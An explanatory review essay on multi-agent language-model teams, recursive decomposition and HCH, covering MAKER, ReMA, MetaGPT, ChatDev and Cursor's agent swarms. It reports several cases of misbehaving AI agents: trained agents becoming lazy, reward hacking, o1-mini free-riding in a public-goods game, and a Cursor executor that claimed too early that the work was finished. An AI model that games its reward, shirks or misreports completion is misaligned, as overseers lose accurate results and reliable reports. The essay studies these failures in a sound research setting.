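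The copies in these systems quite closely resemble those in a basic HCH tree. In the version that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines, a copy receives only the text of its own subproblem and returns only its answer to the copy above. The main difference is that the model at the top of Zhang and colleagues' system can run programs and consult the whole input, so it doesn't have to trust the copies' answers.

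Finding a good way to split a task remained difficult. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other. The model solved 39 per cent of them alone, 51 per cent with recursive calls, and 66 per cent when it also had hints about how to split the problems. Without the hints, recursion lowered its score from 26 to 6 per cent in mathematics and from 40 to 11 per cent in computer science. With the hints, the recursive system did slightly better than the model alone in both subjects. On chess problems, the recursive system scored 93 per cent even without hints, compared with 37 per cent for the model alone. But the recursive system could write programs and the model alone could not, so the gain may be due as much to the programs as to the decomposition.

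Training may partly replace the hints. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of a larger model working recursively on unrelated tasks. The small model's score when working recursively rose by a median of 28 per cent across the four tasks, and it made fewer mistakes.

### A million steps without an error

The best evidence that errors need not accumulate comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In tests from 2025, leading reasoning models that wrote out the moves themselves were reliable only up to five or six disks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system MAKER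 solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without step-by-step reasoning training.

MAKER gives each move to a fresh agent, which sees the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent replies with the next move and the position after it. For each move, the software does the following:

1. It asks for several replies to the same prompt.
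2. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
3. It counts each remaining reply as a vote for that exact move and position.
4. It asks for more replies until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.

Suppose that a reply is right with probability *p*, and that every wrong reply gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for the vote. If votes are independent, the right answer wins with probability

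*p<sup>k</sup>* / (*p<sup>k</sup>* + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

With *p* at 99.9 per cent, taking a single vote per move gives practically no chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35 per cent, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, raises it to 99.9 per cent. Because the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, the same rule would in theory work even for the ten-level HCH tree with 1.1 billion copies. If each copy were right 99 per cent of the time, a lead of five votes at every node would make the tree right about 89 per cent of the time.

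Small steps are essential to the method, because two replies that each contain many moves will rarely match in full. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that, with *p* at 99 per cent, giving each agent ten moves costs about 10 per cent more than giving it one. Giving it a hundred costs about twice as much as giving it one, and giving it a thousand costs about 17,000 times as much.

The calculation also holds only if errors are independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong in both, but a sample that size could easily miss a fault that affects one move in 10,000. Such a fault would affect about a hundred moves in the full puzzle. In the full run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted replies. One move took 18 rounds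 to settle. Discarding long or malformed replies removed many of these shared errors, presumably because such replies came from agents that had become confused in the same way.

Voting works only if the right move is the most common answer at every step. If copies of the model preferred a wrong move at one of the million positions, extra votes would make failure more certain. The Tower of Hanoi suits the method because its moves are so alike. The error rate hardly changed as the researchers added disks, and they could measure it in advance because they knew every correct move.

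MAKER was also given its decomposition in advance. Meyerson and colleagues defined a step as one move and put the strategy in every prompt. For an even number of disks, a player can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, so an agent needs to know only the position and the previous move. The position fits in a line or two, so nobody has to guess what information the next agent will need, and two answers can be compared exactly. A short program could check every move, or simply solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this but say they were testing whether agents can carry out a long plan, not whether they can find one.

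Most of the failures in the earlier trials could not have occurred in MAKER's Hanoi task. The wrong line in Ought's longest relay survived because a player had to understand the whole program to see it, and the judges of the film reviews lacked context that would not fit in a quotation. Wentworth complains that interfaces like the one between two Hanoi moves are scarce, and MAKER had one from the start.

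MAKER nevertheless seriously challenges the view that long chains of fallible copies must break down. If a task has steps of this kind, a cheap model can carry out a million of them. Meyerson and colleagues also see a safety benefit in giving agents narrow jobs, because such agents are easier to audit and have fewer opportunities to collude. HCH's supporters hope for a similar benefit from limiting each copy to a modest question.

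Meyerson and colleagues say the main open question is whether agents can find the steps themselves. In a preliminary version of MAKER, some agents propose ways to split a task in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. The researchers report promising results on multiplying large numbers, though school textbooks already show how to split multiplication into steps.

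## Agents that leave the work to others

A lazy agent is a team member whose contributions have little effect on the result while others do the work. When agents solve a problem by talking, a team with a lazy agent may still get the right answer. MAKER, by contrast, needs a valid reply for every move, so an agent that returns a blank loses its vote.

Laziness in this sense differs from strategic free-riding, in which an agent gains by leaving the work to others. Giving every agent the same goal should remove that incentive, but an agent can become lazy even when it gets the same reward as its partner. Unequal work is not always a failure. In some of the coding pairs that Mediratta and colleagues tested, one agent withdrew and let its partner make all the changes, which at least avoided a merge conflict.

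### Training two agents on one reward

In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train pairs of agents to solve maths problems. In each pair, a planner proposes an approach and monitors progress, and a reasoner carries out the steps. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the choices in its high-scoring attempts more likely.

In the simplest version, the planner writes one plan and the reasoner writes one solution. The reasoner gains a point for a right answer, loses half a point for a wrong answer in the required format, and loses a full point for a wrong answer that isn't in that format. The planner's reward is the average correctness of the solutions written from its plan, with a penalty if it states an answer itself. In the longer version, the two take turns until the planner declares the problem finished. Here both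 use the same weights with different role prompts, and every turn in a run gets the same credit, based on the final result.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the pair of agents in the simple version averaged 53.1 per cent over seven maths tests, compared with 50.5 for a single agent trained by reinforcement learning and 50.2 for the untrained model. The longer version was fragile, and with some settings the agents began producing empty replies after a few turns.

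In another experiment, the planner could split the problem, rewrite it or leave the plan blank. A planner with 1 billion parameters soon settled on leaving it blank. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the penalties for badly formatted plans. The behavior comes close to free-riding, since the planner avoided a penalty and left the reasoner to solve the problem alone. A planner with 8 billion parameters varied its choice with the difficulty of the problem.

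### Measuring an agent's influence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that ReMA's longer version tends to produce lazy reasoners. In one run, the planner and reasoner had to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner returned a blank. The planner then declared the problem finished, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer. The correct answer is 1,260, which the reasoner could have found by counting the letters itself.

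To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each message affects the next one. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text when it produces new text. The measurement has three steps:

1. Record the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words when it can use the whole conversation.
2. Block all attention to one message and record the probabilities again.
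3. Calculate how far the two sets differ, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

If the difference is close to zero, the conversation would have continued in much the same way without the message. The measure should also catch an agent that just copies its partner, because the model can still read the original after the copy is removed. But it measures influence, not usefulness. A reasoner that carefully checks a plan and confirms it may change little, while a bad suggestion may change a lot.

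Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After ReMA's training, the reasoner had much less influence than the planner, and less than it had before. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. A prompt that forbade blank or trivial replies narrowed the gap, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

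The damage to accuracy is much less certain. On a test of 500 problems, Zhang and colleagues report scores of 75.0 per cent for the untrained agents, 74.4 after ReMA's training and 75.6 with the extra prompt. The drop after training is three problems and could easily be chance. It is also unclear which agents the scores come from, because the 75.0 equals Wan and colleagues' result for a single untrained agent, and the 74.4 equals their result for the simple version of ReMA, in which the reasoner replies only once.

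### Why short conversations can win

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the training objective. ReMA divides the effect of each turn by the number of turns in the run, so that long conversations don't dominate training. If *Z<sub>t</sub>* is the change that turn *t* would otherwise make to the model, and *T* is the number of turns, the actual change is

*g<sub>t</sub>* = *Z<sub>t</sub>* / *T*

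Suppose a reasoner can either return a blank, which leads to a run of two turns, or work through the problem, which leads to a run of six. If both runs reach the right answer and *Z<sub>t</sub>* is the same size in each, training reinforces the blank three times as strongly. In general, the shorter run has the larger effect unless *Z<sub>t</sub>* in the longer run is bigger by at least the ratio of the two lengths.

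This explains why training would favour short successes. The formula given by Zhang and colleagues implies that training also penalises short failures more, because dividing by a smaller number makes a penalty larger too, but they claim that it penalises them less. ReMA scores each run against other attempts at the same problem, so the rewards and penalties for blanks will cancel on average if blanks lead to right answers exactly as often as worked replies and successes last as long as failures.

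So something else must give blanks an advantage before the formula can amplify it. One candidate is ReMA's rule that a run scores zero if a reply is too long, which makes a blank safer than a detailed solution. Zhang and colleagues found that runs with lazy behaviour were shorter in the first 20 steps of training, as their explanation requires, but they don't report whether those runs also succeeded more often.

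### Rewarding influence

In training, Zhang and colleagues stopped dividing by the number of turns, added a bonus for influence, and taught the reasoner to discard its earlier replies and start again when it had gone wrong.

To calculate the influence bonus, the software removes a message and measures how much less likely the next message becomes. This effect could depend on the exact wording, so the software averages it over messages with nearly the same meaning in other runs. The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order, presumably by mistake, and would penalise influential messages. A restart earns a bonus if deleting the reasoner's earlier replies makes a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The influence and restart bonuses each have a tenth of the weight of the team's result.

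The table gives average scores over seven maths tests, for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

| Parameters | Untrained | One agent, trained | Pair trained with ReMA | Pair trained with the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6 | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 50.2 | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 55.4 | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

The changes also made training more stable. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after 150 steps, while the changed version kept improving. The influence of both agents grew, so the bonus appears to have worked as intended.

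The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. For the two larger models, about half of the improved pairs' lead over a single agent comes from two tests with only 30 and 40 questions. The improved pairs also learned to restart from examples written with GPT-4o, which may have helped them in other ways. Four of the seven ReMA scores for the 7-billion-parameter model are identical to those Wan and colleagues published for the simple version, so ReMA may not have been trained on the same problems as its rivals.

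Removing one change at a time gives cleaner evidence. On four of the tests, the full method averaged 50 per cent accuracy. The average fell to 45 with the division by turns restored, 44 without the influence bonus and 47 without restarts. Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy for these versions, so the results do not show how much each change reduced laziness.

Zhang and colleagues tried a more obvious remedy, having another model score the quality of every turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. An influence bonus could cause the same problem if agents learned to write messages that change the conversation without improving it. The small weight of the bonus and the reward for right answers limit this risk.

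### Free-riding with separate payoffs

In ReMA's longer version, a reasoner gains nothing by leaving a step to the planner, since both get the same reward. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied agents that did gain. They had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public-goods game, a standard experiment in economics. Each agent receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. Agent *i*, which contributes *c<sub>i</sub>* tokens in a group of *N*, earns

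*π<sub>i</sub>* = 20 − *c<sub>i</sub>* + 1.6 × (total contributions) / *N*

When all seven agents are in one group, each gets back only about 0.23 tokens for every token it contributes. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one agent contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything, it ends up with about 47 tokens and the others with about 27 each. In every round, agents can also choose between a group whose members can pay to reward or punish each other and a group without these options.

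The prompts did not tell the agents what to aim for. Four ordinary models, including GPT-4o, never contributed five tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed five or fewer 69 per cent of the time, and in one explanation it wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". o1-preview did so 51 per cent of the time, but in only a single run of the game.

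Reasoning did not always lead to free-riding. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, free-rode 7 per cent of the time at low effort, never at medium effort, and 30 per cent of the time at high effort, though the high-effort figure again comes from one run. All the reasoning models tested came from OpenAI and are now outdated, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

These results also do not show that copies with a shared goal shirk, because each agent had its own payoff. Each token put into the pool leaves its owner about 0.77 tokens worse off but raises the group's total by 0.6. An agent that cared only about the total would therefore contribute everything, whereas one that cared only about its own tokens would contribute nothing. The o1-mini agents were copies of one model, but under these payoffs that did not make them cooperate. If the members of an HCH tree avoid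 this problem, it is because they share a goal and not merely because they are copies.

### Unequal effort without training

Untrained agents may also do less when they expect others to do the work. People often make less effort in larger groups, which psychologists call social loafing. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested three recent models for this in 22,500 interactions. Each model could work out the answer to a logical problem or go along with others, which was easier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never loafed by the test's measure, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became much less accurate at a group size of two.

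The test left out real exchanges of messages, so it measures how models react to the idea of a group, not how a working team divides labour. Going along with others could also be a sign of deference rather than an attempt to save effort, as in the debates where agents gave up correct answers. The untrained pair that Zhang and colleagues measured is closer to a working team, and both agents contributed, so in that case, at least, the laziness came from training.

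### Who earned the reward

Rewarding every agent for the team's success does not ensure that training teaches each one to contribute. If the planner solves a problem alone and the reasoner returns a blank, the blank gets the same credit as the solution. Credit assignment means deciding how much of a result is due to each action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, notes that in a team the credit has to be divided among agents as well as over time.

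Training can sometimes correct this by trial and error. Suppose the pair is right 70 per cent of the time when the reasoner returns blanks and 75 per cent when it checks the plan. Checking earns more reward on average, but the difference is small compared with the luck in individual runs. It would take more than 600 runs of each kind for the gap to reach twice its standard error. If the planner improves until checking adds nothing, checking no longer earns more reward, and the reasoner can stop without harming the team's results.

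*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), another survey, describes several training methods that give every member the whole team's reward. It notes that one of these methods does not directly address free-riding, and says the most principled alternative is based on the Shapley value. An agent's Shapley value is what it adds to the result, averaged over every order in which the members could join the team. If a planner alone solves 60 per cent of problems, a reasoner alone 50 per cent and the pair 80 per cent, the planner adds 60 points when it joins first and 30 when it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, 45 points, and the reasoner's is 35.

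Calculating these shares exactly requires a result for every possible combination of members, and ten agents have 1,024 combinations, so practical methods estimate them from samples. Zhang and colleagues call their influence bonus "Shapley-inspired", but it averages over similar messages rather than combinations of agents. Rewarding agents for taking part is simpler, but it has the opposite risk, that an orchestrator creates unnecessary helpers to collect a bonus for parallel work.

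Lazy agents are therefore better evidence for Wentworth's view than for Dai's, because it was hard to work out who had contributed even though neither agent had anything to gain from hiding it. But the influence bonus shows that designers can recover some of that information, at least in a team of two.

Iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, mostly avoids the problem because the copies don't share a reward. X learns to reproduce a particular answer to each question, so leaving the answer blank counts as a mistake even if another copy could have made up for it. The problem would return if designers trained the whole tree on whether its final answer was right. In a tree of 1.1 billion copies, that one result would provide almost no information about what any single copy had done.

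## Whether standard operating procedures help

A standard operating procedure is a fixed sequence of steps, roles and required documents that developers write into a team's design. For example, the software might not continue until an agent has written its plan. Companies use such procedures so that employees know what to hand over, to whom and in what form. If agent teams fail mainly because their work is badly organised, procedures should help even when the model stays the same.

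### Documents in MetaGPT and conversations in ChatDev

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, compare free conversation between agents to the telephone game, in which a whispered message changes as it passes from player to player. Their simulated software company therefore works mostly through documents. It would handle the program that tracks household spending like this:

1. The product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, which lists what users want to do and what the program needs.
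2. The architect turns the requirements into a design, with a list of files, the form of the data, and a diagram of how the parts call each other.
3. The project manager divides the design into tasks.
4. The engineer writes the code, tests it and corrects it, with up to three retries.
5. The quality assurance engineer writes further tests.

All the documents go into a shared pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document it needs and starts work only when all of those have arrived. The architect, for instance, waits for the requirements but can ignore the tests. An engineer that needs a requirement looks it up instead of asking the product manager, whose reply might be incomplete.

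Each document is an interface in Wentworth's sense. Hong and colleagues designed the forms once for every program the company might write. Shah expected copies to have this advantage over people. But the forms only collect information that their designers thought to ask for.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also fixes the order of work, from design to coding to testing, but leaves each step to a conversation between two agents, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. They stop when they agree, after ten rounds, or after two revisions that leave the code unchanged. Only their solution goes to the next phase. Before answering, the second agent can ask the first for details, such as the exact name of a library. This temporarily reverses their roles on purpose, but Qian and colleagues also wrote prompts to prevent the agents from swapping roles by accident.

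### What the original experiments measured

Hong and colleagues tested the roles by starting with the engineer alone and adding the others. They scored each program from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless). Once the product manager, architect and project manager had all been added, the average score had risen from 1 to 4, and the average number of manual corrections had fallen from 10 to 2.5. These averages are weak evidence because they come from only two tasks. Each new role also brought its own document, so the gain could come from the roles or the documents.

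There is better evidence for having engineer agents run their code. Doing so raised the share of problems solved by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and by 5.4 points on a set of 427 similar problems.

Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev by stopping it early or removing parts of it. The table gives the percentage of programs with no unfinished placeholders, the percentage that ran, and an overall quality score.

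| Version | No placeholders | Ran | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ChatDev | 56 | 88 | 0.40 |
| Stopped after writing the first code | 41 | 77 | 0.25 |
| Stopped after filling in missing code | 62.5 | 74 | 0.37 |
| Stopped after review | 57.5 | 81 | 0.37 |
| Without requests for details | 47 | 84 | 0.31 |
| Without role prompts | 54 | 58 | 0.22 |

Removing the role prompts hurt the results most, but these prompts contained instructions as well as job titles. For example, the programmer was told to prefer a graphical interface, and the reviewer was told to look carefully for bugs. With review and testing, more programs ran, but fewer were free of placeholders.

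The quality score is the product of the first two measures and a third, the similarity between the text of the request and the code. None of the three measures checks whether a program does what the user asked.

Each of the two papers also found its own system better than the other's. On seven tasks, Hong and colleagues scored MetaGPT's programs at 3.75 out of 4 and ChatDev's at 2.25. Qian and colleagues tested both systems on GPT-3.5 and found that 88 per cent of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41 per cent of MetaGPT's. Each group chose its own tasks and measures.

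### Fewer failures or different ones

Cemri and colleagues compared MetaGPT and ChatDev more independently, running both with GPT-4o on the same 100 programming tasks. MetaGPT had 60 to 68 per cent fewer failures from system design and inter-agent misalignment than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many failures in task verification. They suggest that procedures keep MetaGPT's agents to their instructions, while ChatDev's separate review and testing phases catch more mistakes.

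Their counts for two open models show how much this pattern depends on the model. The table adds up the number of runs, out of 100, in which each failure mode occurred.

| Category | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 230 | 51 | 361 | 304 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 34 | 32 | 279 | 139 |
| Task verification | 29 | 130 | 161 | 137 |
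| Total | 293 | 213 | 801 | 580 |

With each model, MetaGPT had a little over a quarter fewer failures in total. With CodeLlama, it had fewer in all three categories. With Qwen, it had 181 fewer in the first two categories but 101 more in the third, verification, which cancelled more than half of the improvement. A fixed procedure therefore seems to remove some failures and, with some models, to replace others with failures of a different kind.

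The total number of failures is a poor guide to which system works better, because some failures do more harm than others. Of ChatDev's 230 design failures with Qwen, 190 were repeated steps or failures to stop at the right point, which may only waste time, whereas a fault that nobody checks for can reach the user. In the runs with known outcomes, MetaGPT apparently succeeded in 12 of 30 and ChatDev in 10 of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

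It is also unclear whether Cemri and colleagues tested MetaGPT's full procedure. They say its agents include a coder and a verifier, and a "SimpleCoder" appears in one of their published traces, but it is not among the five roles in the original MetaGPT paper. If they used a shorter version without the requirements and design documents, the comparison provides little evidence about whether such documents help.

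### Repairing ChatDev and AG2

A stronger test changes one team's procedure and keeps everything else the same. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev after noticing that its chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive agent before they had covered all the requirements.

Their first repair rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and the test engineer had to look for special cases instead of settling for "generic and superficial" ones. The second turned the fixed sequence into a loop that ended when the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews, or after a maximum number of rounds.

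They also tried two fixes on AG2's pair of maths agents. The first was a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer. The second used three agents (a problem solver, a coder and a verifier), and only the verifier could end the conversation. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Version | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
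| Original | 25.0 | 89.6 | 84.75 | 84.25 |
| Better prompts | 34.4 | 90.3 | 89.75 | 89.00 |
| New structure | 40.6 | 91.5 | 85.50 | 88.83 |

ChatDev originally succeeded on 8 of the 32 programs, which ranged from a body-mass calculator to a chess game. It succeeded on 11 with the new prompts and 13 with the loop. Even if the loop spoiled none of the original successes, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time. On HumanEval, ChatDev solved about one more problem out of 164 with the new prompts and about three more with the loop. The repairs probably helped, but ChatDev still failed on 19 of the 32 programs with the loop.

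Cemri and colleagues attribute the 15.6-point improvement to an added step that checks the program against the task's high-level aim in the main text, but to the review loop that the chief technology officer agent ends in the appendix. These could be the same change if the officer compared each program with the user's request, but the appendix mentions only the reviews. A developer who wants to copy the repair can't tell whether the check or the extra rounds of review mattered more.

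The AG2 results are more precise because they come from six repeats on 200 problems. The better prompt raised scores by about five points with both models. The new structure produced a significant gain with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4, where the gain was less than a point. The new prompt also included the instruction for unsolvable problems, so the checking may not account for the whole gain. But the verifier had the same instruction and did not produce a clear gain with GPT-4.

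Cemri and colleagues conclude from the failures an automated annotator found that new structures work better than new prompts in both systems. However, AG2 solved more problems with the new prompt than with the new structure when it used GPT-4, and about as many when it used GPT-4o. A developer who chose a procedure by its failure count could therefore end up with the less accurate team.

### Planners and workers

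These repairs used small teams and models that are now old. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (late 2025) still described systematic comparisons of team designs as limited, so developers' own accounts are an important source of newer evidence. One comes from Wilson Lin of Cursor, a programming-tools company, whose agents spent about a week writing a web browser.

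*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes a first team that had no hierarchy. Agents used a shared file to see what others were doing and claim tasks, with a lock that let only one of them change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three.

Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Unlike human employees, they had no careers to protect, so conflicting interests do not explain their caution.

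Cursor tried three more designs, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026):

1. A planner wrote a complete plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to continue. This solved many of the coordination problems, but every round took as long as its slowest worker, and the team could not easily change the plan partway through.
2. The executor did the planning as well, and Cursor later removed the judge. The executor now had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge it and decide when the work was finished. It stopped agents that were still working, did their tasks itself and claimed too early that the project was complete.
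3. A main planner divides the project among subplanners, which can divide their parts again. Workers each complete one task in their own copy of the code and report to the planner that requested it. Planners write no code, and workers don't talk to each other.

The third design is close to an HCH tree, but a worker's report also includes concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the plan. If an HCH tree used such reports, a copy asked about a truck's food supply could mention that the truck was stuck in a tunnel. Planners can also respond to a report by creating new tasks.

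Some procedures that sound sensible made Cursor's team of agents work worse. Cursor removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also caused problems, because a single typing error could stop the whole project, and many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor then accepted a small number of errors, and Lin suggests a final clean-up before release.

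The agents wrote more than a million lines of code, and Lin says the result ran almost entirely without human help, though with imperfections. He did not test the designs on a common benchmark, and Cursor changed prompts and reminders along with the roles, so his account is better evidence of the problems that arose than of how much each change helped. It also supports Wentworth's view that people need to test protocols, since Lin found that some ideas from organisational design did not work for agents.

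In July 2026, Cursor compared an old and a new version of its agent system by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the original code. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that teams using the new version passed 73 to 85 per cent of a hidden test after four hours, while those using the old one passed 11 to 77 per cent. All the new teams later reached 100 per cent. In one pair of runs using Grok 4.5, the old team had more than 70,000 merge conflicts and the new one fewer than 1,000.

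Both versions used planners and workers, so dividing the team into those roles was not enough to prevent coordination failures. Cursor's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026) describes two planners that built the same feature in different ways because neither knew about the other. In the Grok runs, the old team wrote three separate packages for handling SQL, the database's query language. Planners now make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. Agents also record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision links to the relevant document.

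A basic HCH tree needs a similar rule, because copies in separate branches can't know that they are deciding the same question, and only a copy above both can keep them from doing so. It is unknown how much Cursor's rule contributed to its results, since the company also changed how agents resolved conflicts and replaced its version control system.

### Which parts of a procedure help

Cursor's design documents and the structured replies that reduced echoing provide some support for requiring documents. Required documents work best when designers know in advance what the next agent will need. They also need room for free text, as in the Cursor workers' reports, to cover what the designers did not anticipate. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) proposes stricter forms, with explicit contracts for how agents behave, structured messages and a fixed series of stages with checks. Software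 can verify that a message has all its required parts, but this does not make the contents correct.

Rules about who may end the work address a specific failure and are easy to add, but they help only if the agent in charge judges well. Cursor's executor had the authority to end the work and still declared the project finished too early. In both of Cemri and colleagues' case studies, such rules came with other changes, so their separate effect is unknown. A developer can also leave less of the decision to the agents. *Caucus V1* (Meiklejohn, 2026) uses software to move two agents through rounds of writing and review, instead of relying mainly on role prompts. This ensures that a review takes place, but the review may still be poor.

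The evidence is strongest for checks, particularly those that give the team new information, as running the code did for MetaGPT's engineer. One of the AG2 conversations published by Cemri and colleagues contains a much weaker check. The problem solver works out that Sara must mow the lawn 17 times to afford a jacket and two pairs of shoes. The coder is prompted to solve the problem independently, but it follows the same steps in Python and, before running the program, predicts that it will confirm the answer. The answer is right, but if the solver had forgotten the second pair of shoes, the coder might well have forgotten it too.

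Giving reviewers different information could make their mistakes less alike. In Cursor's later system, one reviewer saw everything a worker had written, another saw only the finished output, and a third saw only the codebase. The Decoder reports that no single reviewer caught everything and that combining them was more reliable, but gives no figures.

Role titles have the weakest support. Explicit roles made no detectable difference in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied. ChatDev's experiment removed useful instructions along with the titles, so its result can't be attributed to the titles alone. Lin found that forbidding partial work was more effective than reminding agents to finish, and advises developers to give a model only information it doesn't already have. Under that advice, developers wouldn't need to explain what a chief technology officer is, but they would need to specify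 that the work ends only with that officer's approval. They could test how much the titles matter by renaming ChatDev's agents "agent 1" to "agent 5" and leaving their duties unchanged.

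## Teams compared with one agent, and weak models with strong ones

A better procedure can improve a team's results, but the team may still do worse than a single agent that does all the work. A fair comparison gives both the same amount of computation. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time. If three copies answer independently and vote, they will be right about 65 per cent of the time. One agent that answered three times independently and kept its most common answer would do just as well, so the improvement comes from the extra answers rather than from teamwork.

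Many reported gains might come from the extra computation that teams use. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* that teams consistently beat single agents on AIME, a set of hard competition math problems. But the teams wrote about 11 times as many tokens and read about 220 times as many, partly because agents have to read each other's writing. A single agent might have done as well with that much computation.

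In amplification, X can learn from a team that uses far more compute than one copy, so the two don't need equal budgets. But if one copy that thinks for longer does as well as the team, designers could train X on that copy's answers instead. They might still prefer the team for safety rather than ability, because each member answers only a modest question.

### Gains on some tasks and losses on others

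Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or eight on two of the benchmarks, which made 260 configurations in all. The teams had these structures:

- In an independent team, three agents work alone. Software joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
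- In a decentralised team, three agents debate over three rounds.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds and combines their results.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also send each other some messages.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed. Some of the figures come from the relative changes that Kim and colleagues report.

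| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 (centralised) | 55 (independent) |
| Office work | 63 | 66 (decentralised) | 56 (independent) |
| Web research | 32 | 35 (decentralised) | 21 (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 35 (hybrid) | 17 (independent) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52 | 51 (hybrid) | 44 (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 (independent) | 28 (centralised) |

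Financial analysis suits a team because agents can work on its parts separately. One agent can read news about regulation, another can study company filings and a third can look at a firm's operations, while the orchestrator combines what they find. A single agent has to do these tasks in turn, and in Kim and colleagues' example, its analysis covered too little.

The Minecraft tasks are sequential. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks to the crafting grid and makes the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could see the inventory and only the third job was necessary. In an HCH tree, H would presumably answer such an easy question without asking for help. The drop in performance therefore shows the harm in splitting a task that has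 no useful parts, rather than a failure of copies to cooperate on a sensible division.

Kim and colleagues describe the computation as matched, but by their own figures it was not. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, a decentralised team 27 in total, and a centralised team 45. On average, single agents took 7.2 turns and centralised teams 27.7. Both succeeded about equally often overall, but the centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per token. This makes the teams' losses more striking, because extra computation did not prevent them. The gain in financial analysis is harder to interpret, since a single agent with four times as many turns might also have improved.

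Larger teams would need far more turns. Kim and colleagues estimate the number of turns *T* in a run with *n* agents as

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>

By this formula, ten agents need about 157 turns, roughly three times as many as five agents. This is a rough extrapolation from averages over teams with different structures. A basic HCH tree should grow more slowly, because each copy exchanges messages only with the copy above it and the copies it has asked.

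### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of the problems in a task. This is plausible because a team has less room to improve on an agent that already does well, but still has to spend effort coordinating.

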